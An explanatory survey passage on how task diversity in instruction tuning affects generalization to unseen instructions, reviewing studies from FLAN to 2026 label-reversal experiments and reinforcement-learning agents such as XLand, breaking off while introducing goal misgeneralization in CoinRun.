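# Task diversity in instruction tuning and generalization to unseen instructions

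## What instruction tuning is and what counts as an unseen instruction

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples, each containing an instruction, often an input, and the desired response. They hope the model will then follow instructions that appeared in none of the examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described the method under this name in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 62 existing datasets, which they had rewritten as requests such as translating a sentence or judging a review.

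Nobody can write training examples for every request that users will make, so instruction tuning is only as good as the model's ability to handle requests the examples don't cover. Much of the research is about how much this ability depends on the number and variety of training tasks. The answer depends partly on what counts as an unseen instruction.

### From predicting text to answering a request

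Before instruction tuning, pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it does not reliably learn to do what a request asks. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, call pretrained models text-completion models for this reason. For example, a pretrained model might continue the line "Is this review positive or negative?" with another survey question.

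Fine-tuning means any further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Someone who only wants to sort reviews into positive and negative can fine-tune a model on labelled reviews and leave instructions out altogether. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks together, with a description of each in words. One training example might look like this:

- Instruction: Classify the sentiment of the following text as positive or negative.
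- Input: A warm, funny film from beginning to end.
- Response: positive

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model did on such an example, and this number is the loss. Write I for the instruction, x for the input and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the response. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response given the instruction and the input:

L = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | I, x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

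Suppose the response is the single token "positive". The loss is 0.22 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss across all the examples.

The sum runs over response tokens only. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) used this form in *OPT-IML* to tune Meta's OPT models. The model receives the instruction and the input but is not trained to predict them. Excluding these prompt tokens from the loss is a convention. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on the prompt and response tokens, and the conventional setting did not have the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and training data. The best weights beat it by about 6.55% on average. Some of that margin probably comes from picking the best of 35 weightings after seeing the scores, but it is fair to conclude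 that nobody has shown the standard loss to be the right one.

A model can reach a low loss without using the instruction. Suppose that every film review in the training data came with a request for its sentiment. Then p(y | I, x) equals p(y | x), and a model that ignored the instruction and labelled every review would do as well as one that used it. Training penalises this shortcut only if similar inputs also appear with instructions that call for something else. Wei and colleagues added a little of this variety. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and up to three of them reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. The other templates reworded the original task.

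### What a task is, and how researchers count them

A task here is a mapping from inputs to outputs that one instruction describes. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra et al., 2022) gives each task t an instruction Iₜ and a set of input–output pairs (x, y). A model M performs the task if M(Iₜ, x) = y for those pairs. The model needs the instruction because the same input can have different correct outputs in different tasks. For example, sentiment classification maps a text to "positive" or "negative", while translation into French maps the same text to a French sentence.

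Although the definition is clear, papers count tasks differently. Super-NaturalInstructions has 1,616 tasks with one instruction each. Wang and colleagues list the 2021 collection of Wei and colleagues at 62 tasks and 620 instructions, and PromptSource at 176 tasks and 2,052 instructions. Iyer and colleagues, who merged eight collections into one of 1,991 tasks, count 70 tasks in the Wei collection and 280 in PromptSource. They also use "task" and "dataset" as synonyms, so two sets of film reviews with the same two labels count as two tasks. Readers therefore learn rather little from a claim that a model was trained on 1,600 tasks unless they know whether these are datasets, instructions or kinds of work.

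### What can be new at test time

A held-out task is one that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing. It can be "unseen" in at least six ways, depending on what is new to the model. The table gives an example of each, for a model whose training included sentiment classification of film reviews.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The input | A film review that was not in the training data |
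| The wording | "Does this reviewer sound pleased or displeased?" |
| The dataset, for a known task | Sentences from financial news, to label as positive or negative |
| The task type | "Does the second sentence follow from the first?", when no training task asked about inference |
| A constraint | "Classify the sentiment and answer in capital letters." |
| A conflict with a known task | "Classify the sentiment, then give the opposite label." |

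Iyer and colleagues tested models on three kinds of unseen material: new examples of training tasks, new tasks from categories used in training, and tasks from categories excluded from training. The third kind follows the strict definition of a held-out task, under which training excludes every task of the same type. Wei and colleagues also used this definition. Even then, training and test tasks can contain the same text if they draw on the same sources. To check for this, Iyer and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both a training task and a test task, and manually inspected about 14,000 task pairs in which more than 1% of the test set overlapped.

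Constraints and conflicting instructions do not fit on this scale. A constraint adds a requirement to the response without changing the task. If a program can check the requirement, as with capital letters or a word limit, it is a verifiable constraint. A conflicting instruction asks for a response other than the usual one for a familiar task. For example, it might swap the labels for positive and negative reviews. The reviews, the labels and the skill of telling praise from complaint are all familiar, but the link between input and response has changed. A model that has never seen an inference task may have no habitual response to it, whereas a model that has labelled thousands of reviews has a strong habit of giving the usual labels. If it gives the usual label despite the instruction, the response is a familiar-task default.

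### The same reviews under two instructions

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran this comparison on five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of instruction-tuned models. They gave each model the same texts with two instructions, one to classify the sentiment and one to return the opposite sentiment, and averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction. They counted whichever label, "positive" or "negative", the model scored higher as its first word as its answer, so it could not refuse or hedge. They also switched off the models' written reasoning.

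Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate. It takes the texts that a model labels correctly under the standard instruction, and gives the share for which the model returns the true label again when the instruction asks for the opposite. Conditioning on correct answers separates a model that cannot tell the sentiment from a model that can tell it and will not reverse it. These are the results on 1,066 film-review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, in percent:

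| Model size (parameters) | Correct under standard instruction | True label returned when asked for the opposite | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 82.5 | 83.3 | 93.6 |
| 2 billion | 84.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 89.1 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
| 9 billion | 90.4 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| 27 billion | 92.0 | 14.0 | 8.6 |

The smallest model handles ordinary reviews well enough but fails almost completely on the reversed instruction, as expected of a model whose answer depends on the review alone. Judged only by the first column, all five models would appear to follow instructions about sentiment. The reviews have been public since 2005, and some may have been in the training data, which would raise accuracy in the first column, but the second column uses the same reviews.

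The largest model mostly follows the instruction, so instruction tuning does not always produce this failure. The failure rate also does not fall steadily with model size. The 9-billion-parameter model does worse here than the 4-billion one, and its failure rate varied across the three wordings with a standard deviation of 37 points. New wording and conflict are separate kinds of novelty in principle, but they interact in the mid-sized models. All five models also come from one family, and Farajidizaji and Raina point out that their results show when models fail but do not explain why.

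A model may follow a conflicting instruction on one familiar task and give its default answer on another. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, told models to swap the labels in nine classification datasets, with 100 examples for each set of labels. On one set of film reviews, the ChatGPT of the time scored 1 point higher with swapped labels than with the normal ones, and GPT-4 lost only 5 points. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs where the labels are "entailment" and "contradiction", the same two models lost 96 and 99 points. Those models are long out of date, and the 2026 results show that a much smaller system can now reverse a sentiment label most of the time, but passing the sentiment test still doesn't show that a model will follow such instructions on other tasks.

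### Task diversity as three quantities

The task diversity of training data has at least three parts: the number of different tasks or instructions, the number of examples for each, and how much the instructions differ in meaning (semantic diversity).

When the amount of training data is fixed, increasing one of the first two means reducing the other. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) made this trade-off explicit with an artificial task in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Each instruction is a rule for rewriting strings of letters, and each input is a string. For example, the rule "replace *ab* with *q*" turns *cabd* into *cqd*. With I rules and S strings per rule, the training set has I × S examples, and the researchers held this product at 1,000,000. The later *Only-IF* (2024) reports experiments with the same number of training examples.

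| Different instructions | Examples of each |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 |

Each row takes the same amount of compute to train on. Further down the table, the model is trained on more kinds of request, with fewer examples of each. Without a fixed total, a study that adds tasks usually adds examples too, so it can't show which of the two helped. The even split is a simplification, since real collections have a few very common instructions and many rare ones. Zhang and colleagues also varied the split, and found that a very uneven one has much the same effect as having fewer instructions.

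Semantic diversity is harder to quantify. In their experiments with strings, Zhang and colleagues restricted it by allowing only rules of a certain shape, such as rules about strings with repeated letters like *aaabbbccc*. Thousands of different rules can have this shape, but they all look alike. The equivalent in ordinary language would be a set of 500 instructions that all ask for the sentiment of something, compared with a set of 500 that ask for sentiment, translation, arithmetic and summaries. Only the mixed set contains much evidence that the instruction matters, because a model trained on the sentiment set could ignore the instruction, always answer "positive" or "negative", and do just as well in training.

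### The instruction as a goal

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has a closely related problem. An ordinary agent has a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in a situation s. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also depends on a goal g, which someone supplies as input. A robot arm with such a policy can reach for the red block or the blue one on the same table, depending on g. The reward also depends on g. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) treats agents that take instructions in ordinary language as an extension of this idea, with the instruction replacing g.

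Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, described language models in the same terms. The instruction is the goal, the input text and whatever the model has produced so far are the situation, and the next token is the action. A language model that takes an instruction and an input is then, formally, a goal-conditioned policy. This let them borrow a training method from goal-conditioned agents. The method takes an unsuccessful attempt and rewrites the goal to match what the attempt achieved. To stop the model from learning to give the same output whatever the instruction, as in the sentiment example, they also added a loss term that makes a response less probable under instructions it does not belong to.

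Findings about reinforcement learning agents do not automatically apply to instruction-tuned models, even though the two are formally similar. The standard agent starts with no knowledge and learns from rewards, while an instruction-tuned model starts from pretraining and, in the basic method, imitates written responses. The agent also usually receives its goal as a separate input, whereas a language model receives the instruction and the input in one stream of tokens and has to identify which part is the instruction. Still, both can learn a policy in which the goal or instruction makes little difference. A related failure in agents is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal.

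The main question in this research is whether training on varied tasks teaches a model to follow the instruction itself, or only gives it more familiar tasks to match new ones against. Ordinary held-out tasks are weak evidence on this question, because a model trained on 1,600 tasks will often have seen one similar enough to produce a good answer. The two explanations predict different responses when the most similar familiar task gives the wrong answer, such as when the model is given a glowing review and asked for the opposite label.

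## 2021 to 2022: training on more tasks improves results on held-out tasks

The first large studies tested instruction tuning on ordinary held-out tasks and generally found that training on more tasks improved results. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 public task collections released between September 2021 and December 2022. The earliest has 62 tasks and the largest has about 2,000. The models from those years are obsolete, so their absolute scores matter less now than how fast results improved as researchers added tasks and where the improvement slowed.

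### Adding types of task

Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test a cluster, they trained a separate copy of their 137-billion-parameter model on the other clusters, leaving out any that were closely related to the test cluster. For example, the model tested on natural language inference was not trained on paraphrase datasets.

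They called the tuned model FLAN and tested it zero-shot, with an instruction but no worked examples in the prompt. When prompted with the wording that had done best in development, FLAN beat GPT-3, an untuned OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets. Tuning did little for tasks that already look like text completion, such as choosing the right ending for a sentence, and FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven such datasets. A pretrained model can do these tasks without an instruction, so instruction tuning helps less.

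To measure the effect of task variety, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters (inference, commonsense reasoning, and questions answered from memory) and trained on between one and seven of the others, starting with the cluster that had the most datasets. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis and was still rising at seven clusters.

The clusters were added in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show which ones helped most. Sentiment analysis may have added little because of its content, or because the model had already learned the same things from earlier clusters. Each new cluster also added new datasets, so the experiment can't show whether new types of task help more than additional tasks of the old types.

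Iyer and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale, with a 30-billion-parameter OPT model and 4, 16, 64 and 93 task categories. They also started with the largest categories, and the first four already contained 673 tasks. Going from 4 categories to 93 raised the average zero-shot score from 42.2 to 44.7. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average fell from 56.9 to 56.0.

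These changes are small for an increase from 673 tasks to 1,531. The averages also combine large gains and large losses. The zero-shot score on grammar correction, a fully held-out category, rose from 65.6 to 85.4, while the score on word analogies, also held out, fell from 32.5 to 13.5. Most of the benefit of variety may come from the step from one type of task to seven, which the FLAN curve covers, and Iyer and colleagues began well past seven.

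### Adding wordings and datasets

Untuned models were very sensitive to how a request was worded. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 on one inference task with ten different wordings. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the wording from OpenAI's own paper and a median of 53% with the other nine, which is close to chance.

Sanh and colleagues built their own model, T0, from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model. They invited the research community to write prompts, and 36 people contributed 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The team trained T0 on part of this collection and held out four types of task, which included 11 test datasets. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the 11, despite being about 16 times smaller.

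For each test dataset they reported the median score across all its prompts and the spread, measured as the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). A small spread means that the result depends little on the wording. They then varied the number of prompts per dataset and the number of datasets separately:

| Change in the training data | Median score | Spread across wordings |
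|---|---|---|
| From 1 prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 | Rose on 8 of 11 test datasets | Shrank on 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 prompts to 8.03, by adding prompts that change the task | Rose on 9 of 11 | Shrank on 8 of 11 |
| From 39 datasets to 49 | Rose on 5 of 5 | Shrank on 1 of 5 |
| From 49 datasets to 55 | Rose on 5 of 5 | Shrank on 2 of 5 |

Training on more prompts per dataset usually improved the model's results and made it less sensitive to wording. All the models in that comparison trained for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the difference. Adding more datasets raised the median every time but usually did little to reduce the sensitivity. The remaining sensitivity is partly an artefact, because on some datasets a few prompts always did badly, so the spread widened as the others improved.

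The additional datasets also introduced new types of task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more datasets from the effect of new task types. T0 had held out coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and word-sense disambiguation, whereas the model with 55 datasets held out only inference and a set of novel test tasks.

Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from adding templates. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their own prompts differed more from one another. In one, for example, the user says he is an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether he can merge two questions. They did not test this suggestion, but it would mean that ten near-identical phrasings help little more than one.

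Some prompts change the task. A typical one supplies an answer and asks for a plausible question. Longpre and colleagues call this input inversion. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model without it, the model's zero-shot score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Its average on tasks from the training collection stayed at 73.8%.

Inverted tasks make it harder for a model to tell from the input alone what to do. That may be why inversion helped only on new tasks, although Longpre and colleagues did not test this explanation. Iyer and colleagues had removed all inverted templates from their collection because these made it hard to assign tasks to categories. If the MMLU result carries over to their models, removing the templates substantially reduced performance on new tasks.

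### Adding tasks by the hundred

The 2021 collections were too small to show what happens beyond a few dozen datasets. Wang and colleagues assembled Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. They set aside 12 types for testing, which contain 154 tasks, including 119 in English. They removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. They trained T5 models on these tasks and called the resulting models Tk-Instruct.

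Many of the test tasks ask for free text, which has no single correct form, so Wang and colleagues scored outputs with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has k words, the output m words and the reference n words, the usual version of the score is

F = 2k / (m + n)

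multiplied by 100. Suppose the reference is "The film is worth seeing" and the model writes "The film is not worth seeing". Then k is 5, m is 6 and n is 5, and the score is 91 for a sentence that means the opposite. For one-word labels, ROUGE-L is the same as accuracy, because the word either matches or it doesn't.

Wang and colleagues checked the measure against human judgement. Across several models, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.998 with the share of outputs that raters found at least as good as the reference. That supports using it to rank models on the whole collection. On a single task it can mislead, and they point out that a model can score well on error correction by copying the input. These are the results on the 119 English tasks, with a definition and two worked examples in each prompt:

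| Method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 |
| Copying the answer from a worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, no instruction tuning | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5, 11 billion, trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human preferences. Its training data are not public, so they may have included some of the test tasks.

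Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on random subsets of different sizes drawn from the 757 tasks. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. A model trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4, and the one trained on all 757 scored 54.3, a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling. If the 11-billion-parameter model improved at the same rate, it would need about 40 times as many training tasks to match the model trained directly on the test tasks.

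Adding more examples of each task helped far less. The score stopped improving at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 examples in total. This partly separates the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of the amount of data. If extra examples of the existing tasks don't raise the score beyond 64, the gain from adding tasks must come mainly from the tasks being different. The later string-rewriting experiments test this more directly because they keep the total number of examples fixed.

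### From one thousand tasks to two thousand

Iyer and colleagues extended the curve to 1,531 training tasks and reported results at all three of their levels of novelty. They trained every model for 2,000 steps, so a model with more tasks spent less time on each. The table gives zero-shot scores for the 30-billion-parameter model, mostly in ROUGE-L:

| Test tasks | 16 training tasks | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,531 |
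|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (type held out) | 17.1 | 21.2 | 51.2 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| Grammar correction (type held out) | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Question answering (new tasks, known type) | 15.3 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| MMLU (new tasks, known type) | 25.4 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 38.5 | 39.3 |
| Question answering (new examples of training tasks) | 86.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
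| Average of all categories | 28.7 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 44.5 | 44.7 |

Adding training tasks hardly changed performance on the tasks the model was trained on, so the additions helped only with new tasks. The gains on new tasks were large but uneven. On MMLU, where each question has four options, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing until it was trained on somewhere between 256 and 1,024 tasks.

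The average then almost stopped rising. It had gained 3.4 points per doubling between 256 and 1,024 tasks, a rate that predicts another 2 points by 1,531 tasks, but it gained only 0.2. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average fell by 0.9. The steady logarithmic growth that Wang and colleagues found did not continue here, but these results are not enough to establish a ceiling, because the validation sets had at most 250 examples per task and the last step was only about half a doubling.

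The gains from adding tasks did continue in a different model family. Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of the Flan 2022 collection, from 8 tasks up to all 1,836. Google had first used this collection to train Flan-T5 and the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the task count, and every size except the smallest did best with all the tasks. Performance on tasks already in training peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less for larger models.

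Longpre and colleagues infer that the largest models could benefit from thousands more tasks, but they warn against expecting returns beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to quality and diversity. Their results support this warning. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 1,556 of the collection's 1,836 tasks, yet removing it from a mixture that weighted all sources equally lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points, from 47.3% to 46.8%. Removing the much smaller set of FLAN tasks lowered it by 1.6 points.

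A random subset of 100 tasks would contain about 15 from outside Super-NaturalInstructions, and a subset of 800 would contain about 120. Some of the apparent benefit of more tasks in the logarithmic curve may therefore come from including more of the few sources that help with exam questions.

### How large the model has to be

Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment at five model sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger models had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

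Two results count against the capacity explanation. Sanh and colleagues found gains in a model with only 3 billion parameters. In the Flan 2022 experiment, even T5-Base, with well under a billion parameters, was still improving on held-out questions with 1,836 training tasks. It is therefore unlikely that 40 tasks used up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

Sanh and colleagues offered two other explanations, the greater variety of their prompts and the way T5 models are pretrained. T5 has one component that reads the input and another that writes the output, and its pretraining consists largely of filling in missing pieces of text. FLAN and GPT-3 only continue text from left to right.

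OPT models also work from left to right, so the results of Iyer and colleagues bear on this second explanation. They tested three sizes, before and after instruction tuning, on 14 held-out datasets. The average zero-shot gain at 1.3 billion parameters was 2.5 points, which looks like evidence that small left-to-right models can benefit too. But nearly all of the gain came from two inference datasets, CB and RTE:

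| Model size (parameters) | Gain over all 14 datasets | Gain on CB and RTE | Gain on the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.5 | 18.8 | −0.2 |
| 30 billion | 7.1 | 39.6 | 1.7 |
| 175 billion | 6.8 | 23.9 | 3.9 |

Outside those two datasets, the smallest model gained nothing and the largest gained the most. This resembles the FLAN result more than the T5 results, which weakly supports the idea that the type of model matters. But the model families also differ in their pretraining data and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type.

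Model size and task variety could partly replace each other. Wang and colleagues found that T5-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128. Training on about six times as many tasks gave much the same result as using a model about four times the size.

Useful instruction following does not generally require 8 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with a tenth as many, handled ordinary sentiment requests well in 2026 but rarely handled the reversed ones.

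### Models learned the format of their instructions

Wei and colleagues trained two versions of the model without instructions to test whether the gains on held-out tasks came mostly from practice on many tasks rather than from the instructions. One version received only the input, such as an English sentence, and learned to produce the French translation. The other also received a label naming the task and dataset before the input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters.

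The comparison somewhat favours FLAN, because the model trained on bare inputs was tested with instructions, which its tuning had never included. Wei and colleagues tested the version trained on dataset names with names as well as instructions, and it still fell short. But the name of an unfamiliar dataset gives a model much less information than a sentence describing the task. The experiment shows that a model needs instructions in training to do well with instructions in testing, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned to use the content of those instructions.

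Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on format when they varied what the prompt contained. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on task definitions, on pairs of worked examples, or on both, and tested each model on all three formats. The scores are in ROUGE-L:

| Training format | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
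| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained on definitions alone scores 12.9 points lower than a model trained on examples when both are given only examples. The opposite mismatch is worse, as the model trained on examples falls from 49.3 to 22.4 when it is given only a definition, even though a definition states what the task is. Training on both formats removes most of the problem, so the weakness comes more from the training data than from the models.

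T0 scored 32.3 on the 119 English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, compared with 30.2 for the same T5 model without instruction tuning and 28.5 for copying the answer from a worked example. T0's training prompts were mostly short and varied, while the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions average 57 words, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this difference in style explains the low score. If they are right, most of what T0 gained from its training did not carry over to the new style, even though a human reader would find these instructions clearer than T0's training prompts.

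Instructions sometimes lowered accuracy. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a description continues, T0's median accuracy was 33.65% with instructions in the prompts and 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions.

The mix of training formats mattered at larger scales too. When Iyer and colleagues sampled their collections in proportion to size, Super-NaturalInstructions made up 71% of the training examples and FLAN 5%. The model trained on this mixture scored 79.2 on held-out tasks in FLAN's format. The nine other mixtures they tried each had at least 20% from FLAN, and models trained on those scored between 81.2 and 91.2 on the same tasks. None of these results shows whether a model follows the meaning of an instruction in a format it was trained on. From 2022 onwards, researchers found in experiments that models can do well on held-out tasks without using that meaning.

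### Why the curves differ

The studies can't be plotted together to find the number of tasks at which returns diminish, because FLAN counts clusters, T0 counts datasets and Super-NaturalInstructions counts individual task definitions. Longpre and colleagues compared three collections by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each. The model scored 35.6% on zero-shot MMLU after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has some 1,600 tasks. It scored 41.4% with the 62 datasets of the original FLAN collection and 46.1% with an extended version of the T0 collection. Ranking the collections by task count would have given almost the reverse order.

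The studies also define "held out" differently. Longpre and colleagues count MMLU as held out because none of its questions were in training. Iyer and colleagues count it as a new task of a known type because the training data contain plenty of other question answering. As a random sample of training tasks grows, it becomes more likely to include a task closely related to any given test task. This must explain some of the rise in the curves, and is easiest to suspect in the OPT results for question answering, which rose from 15.3 to 65.1. It can't be the whole explanation, because the results for cause and effect also rose steeply, from 17.1 to 62.1, with that entire category excluded from training.

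Models trained on nearly identical task lists can perform very differently. Longpre and colleagues estimate that Flan 2022 contains 94% of the tasks in the OPT collection, and that the OPT collection lacks very few of the tasks in Flan 2022. Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 50.3% on MMLU, slightly more than the 49.1% scored by the OPT model with 175 billion. The two models differ in their base model, templates, proportions of each source and use of worked examples in training. Any of these differences could affect the scores more than adding another thousand tasks would.

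Scoring also affects the results. Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers in their classification prompts, and Sanh and colleagues scored only the permitted answers and took the most probable. With the second method, a model cannot lose points by answering "The comment is offensive" when the reference is "toxic". ROUGE-L on free text penalises such an answer, so a model can improve its score just by learning the form of the answers.

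The OPT results suggest that this effect was large. On toxic-language detection, the model trained on 16 tasks scored 10.8 zero-shot and 56.4 with five worked examples in the prompt. After training on 1,531 tasks, it scored 61.6 without examples. Five examples were therefore enough to produce about 90% of that improvement. Examples can convey something about the task, but they also show which words the answer should use. A small change in the training data could weaken this knowledge. When Iyer and colleagues added ordinary dialogue as 0.5% of the mixture, the zero-shot score for detecting stereotypes fell from 58.9 to 51.9. They inspected the outputs and traced the drop to answers in the wrong format.

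## 2021 to 2025: what varied training does for reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a similar question with agents in simulated worlds, where researchers can generate new levels automatically and compute the reward exactly. One team trained an agent on hundreds of thousands of games, and it could then pursue goals it had never received before. Another team trained agents on 100,000 levels of one game, and they pursued the wrong goal once a single detail changed. Much of the difference probably comes from what varied during training.

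### Goals written as formulas

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D environment in which a program generates both the landscapes and the games. An agent shares each world with one or two other players. At every step it receives a first-person image, a signal for whether it is holding something, and its goal. It does not receive the reward as an input, so it must infer from what it sees whether it has met the goal.

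Each goal is a logical formula about physical relations between players, objects and floors. The relations are being near, on, seeing or holding something, and their negations. A goal joins relations with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or". For example:

g = (hold purple sphere AND near yellow sphere) OR (see opponent)

The reward at each step is 1 if all the relations in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise. Unlike robot policies that take instructions in words, the XLand agent always gets its goal in this notation, so it never encounters new wording. With about 200 relations, and up to three options of three relations each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals. The agent trained on about 700,000 games.

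The notation also lets researchers measure how different two goals are, which is much harder for instructions in ordinary language. The distance between two goals is the share of possible combinations of relations in which only one of them gives a reward. For example, "hold the purple sphere" and "hold the purple sphere and see the opponent" involve two relations, each of which can be true or false, so there are four combinations. The goals disagree only when the agent holds the sphere without seeing the opponent, so the distance is 0.25.

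For testing, Stooke and colleagues generated 1,678 world and game pairs and combined each with seven kinds of co-player to make 11,746 tasks. They kept these worlds and games out of training. They steered training with a validation set that excluded any world or game within a set distance of the test set. They also wrote another 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

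In the terms used for language models, most of these are new tasks of a known type. The test goals were new combinations of relations the agent had practised, and the agent had to pursue them in new worlds.

### What the XLand agent could do

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks where it earned none and judged all of them impossible. Nearly all required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a fault in the physics simulation had put the object out of reach.

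The agent counts as scoring on a game if it is rewarded on just one of 900 steps. A stricter measure compares its score with an estimate of the best score that trained agents can reach on the same game. The agent reached at least 82% of that estimate on about nine in ten test games.

The agent also failed at a solvable version of the "impossible" tasks. In this hand-written task, it had to get another player onto a particular floor, and that player was programmed to follow it. The agent never led the player there, although it learned to do so after about 30 minutes of further training. In another task, the agent fell into a chasm and could not get out, when it should have built a ramp across. None of the hundreds of thousands of games it had trained on contained an inescapable pit.

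The agent needed tasks of suitable difficulty as well as variety. Many randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so a program kept selecting tasks on which the current agent did better than a random player but did not yet score highly. Without this selection, the score at the 10th percentile of test games fell by about 65%. Stooke and colleagues did not vary the number of goals in these comparisons, so XLand has no equivalent of the language-model curves that plot performance against the number of training tasks.

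### Whether the agent used its goal

An agent could score on many new tasks through general habits, such as picking things up and exploring, without using its goal. The best evidence that the XLand agent used its goal is an experiment in which Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. They used 500 tasks with one relation each and kept the other players still. After the change, the agent scored almost the same as when they also reset its memory, as if a new episode had begun.

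The agent's design made the goal easier to use. One part of the network processed the images without access to the goal, and a separate module used the goal to pick out the relevant parts of its output. When Stooke and colleagues replaced this design with a simpler one, the score at the 10th percentile fell by roughly 30%, on top of the loss from an earlier simplification.

They also checked whether the network's internal activity contained information about the goal. They recorded this activity over 30,000 episodes and grouped similar patterns into clusters. They counted a property as represented if the cluster alone let them predict whether the property was true with at least 80% accuracy.

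The module that encodes the goal represented how many options the goal had, but the later module that combined the goal with the images did not. The network also represented whether the agent was currently earning a reward. Stooke and colleagues found no sign that the network represented all the relations in the goal, including those in options the agent was not pursuing. They infer that the agent attends mainly to the option it is pursuing at the time.

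These findings are consistent with an agent that uses its goal, but they are weaker evidence than the change of goal in mid-episode. The network was also trained to predict which of the goal's relations were true, so its ability to recognise a rewarding state is not surprising. A property can also be readable from a network without affecting what the agent does.

### One goal and 100,000 levels

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues varied the game levels but kept the goal the same. They used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin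 was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

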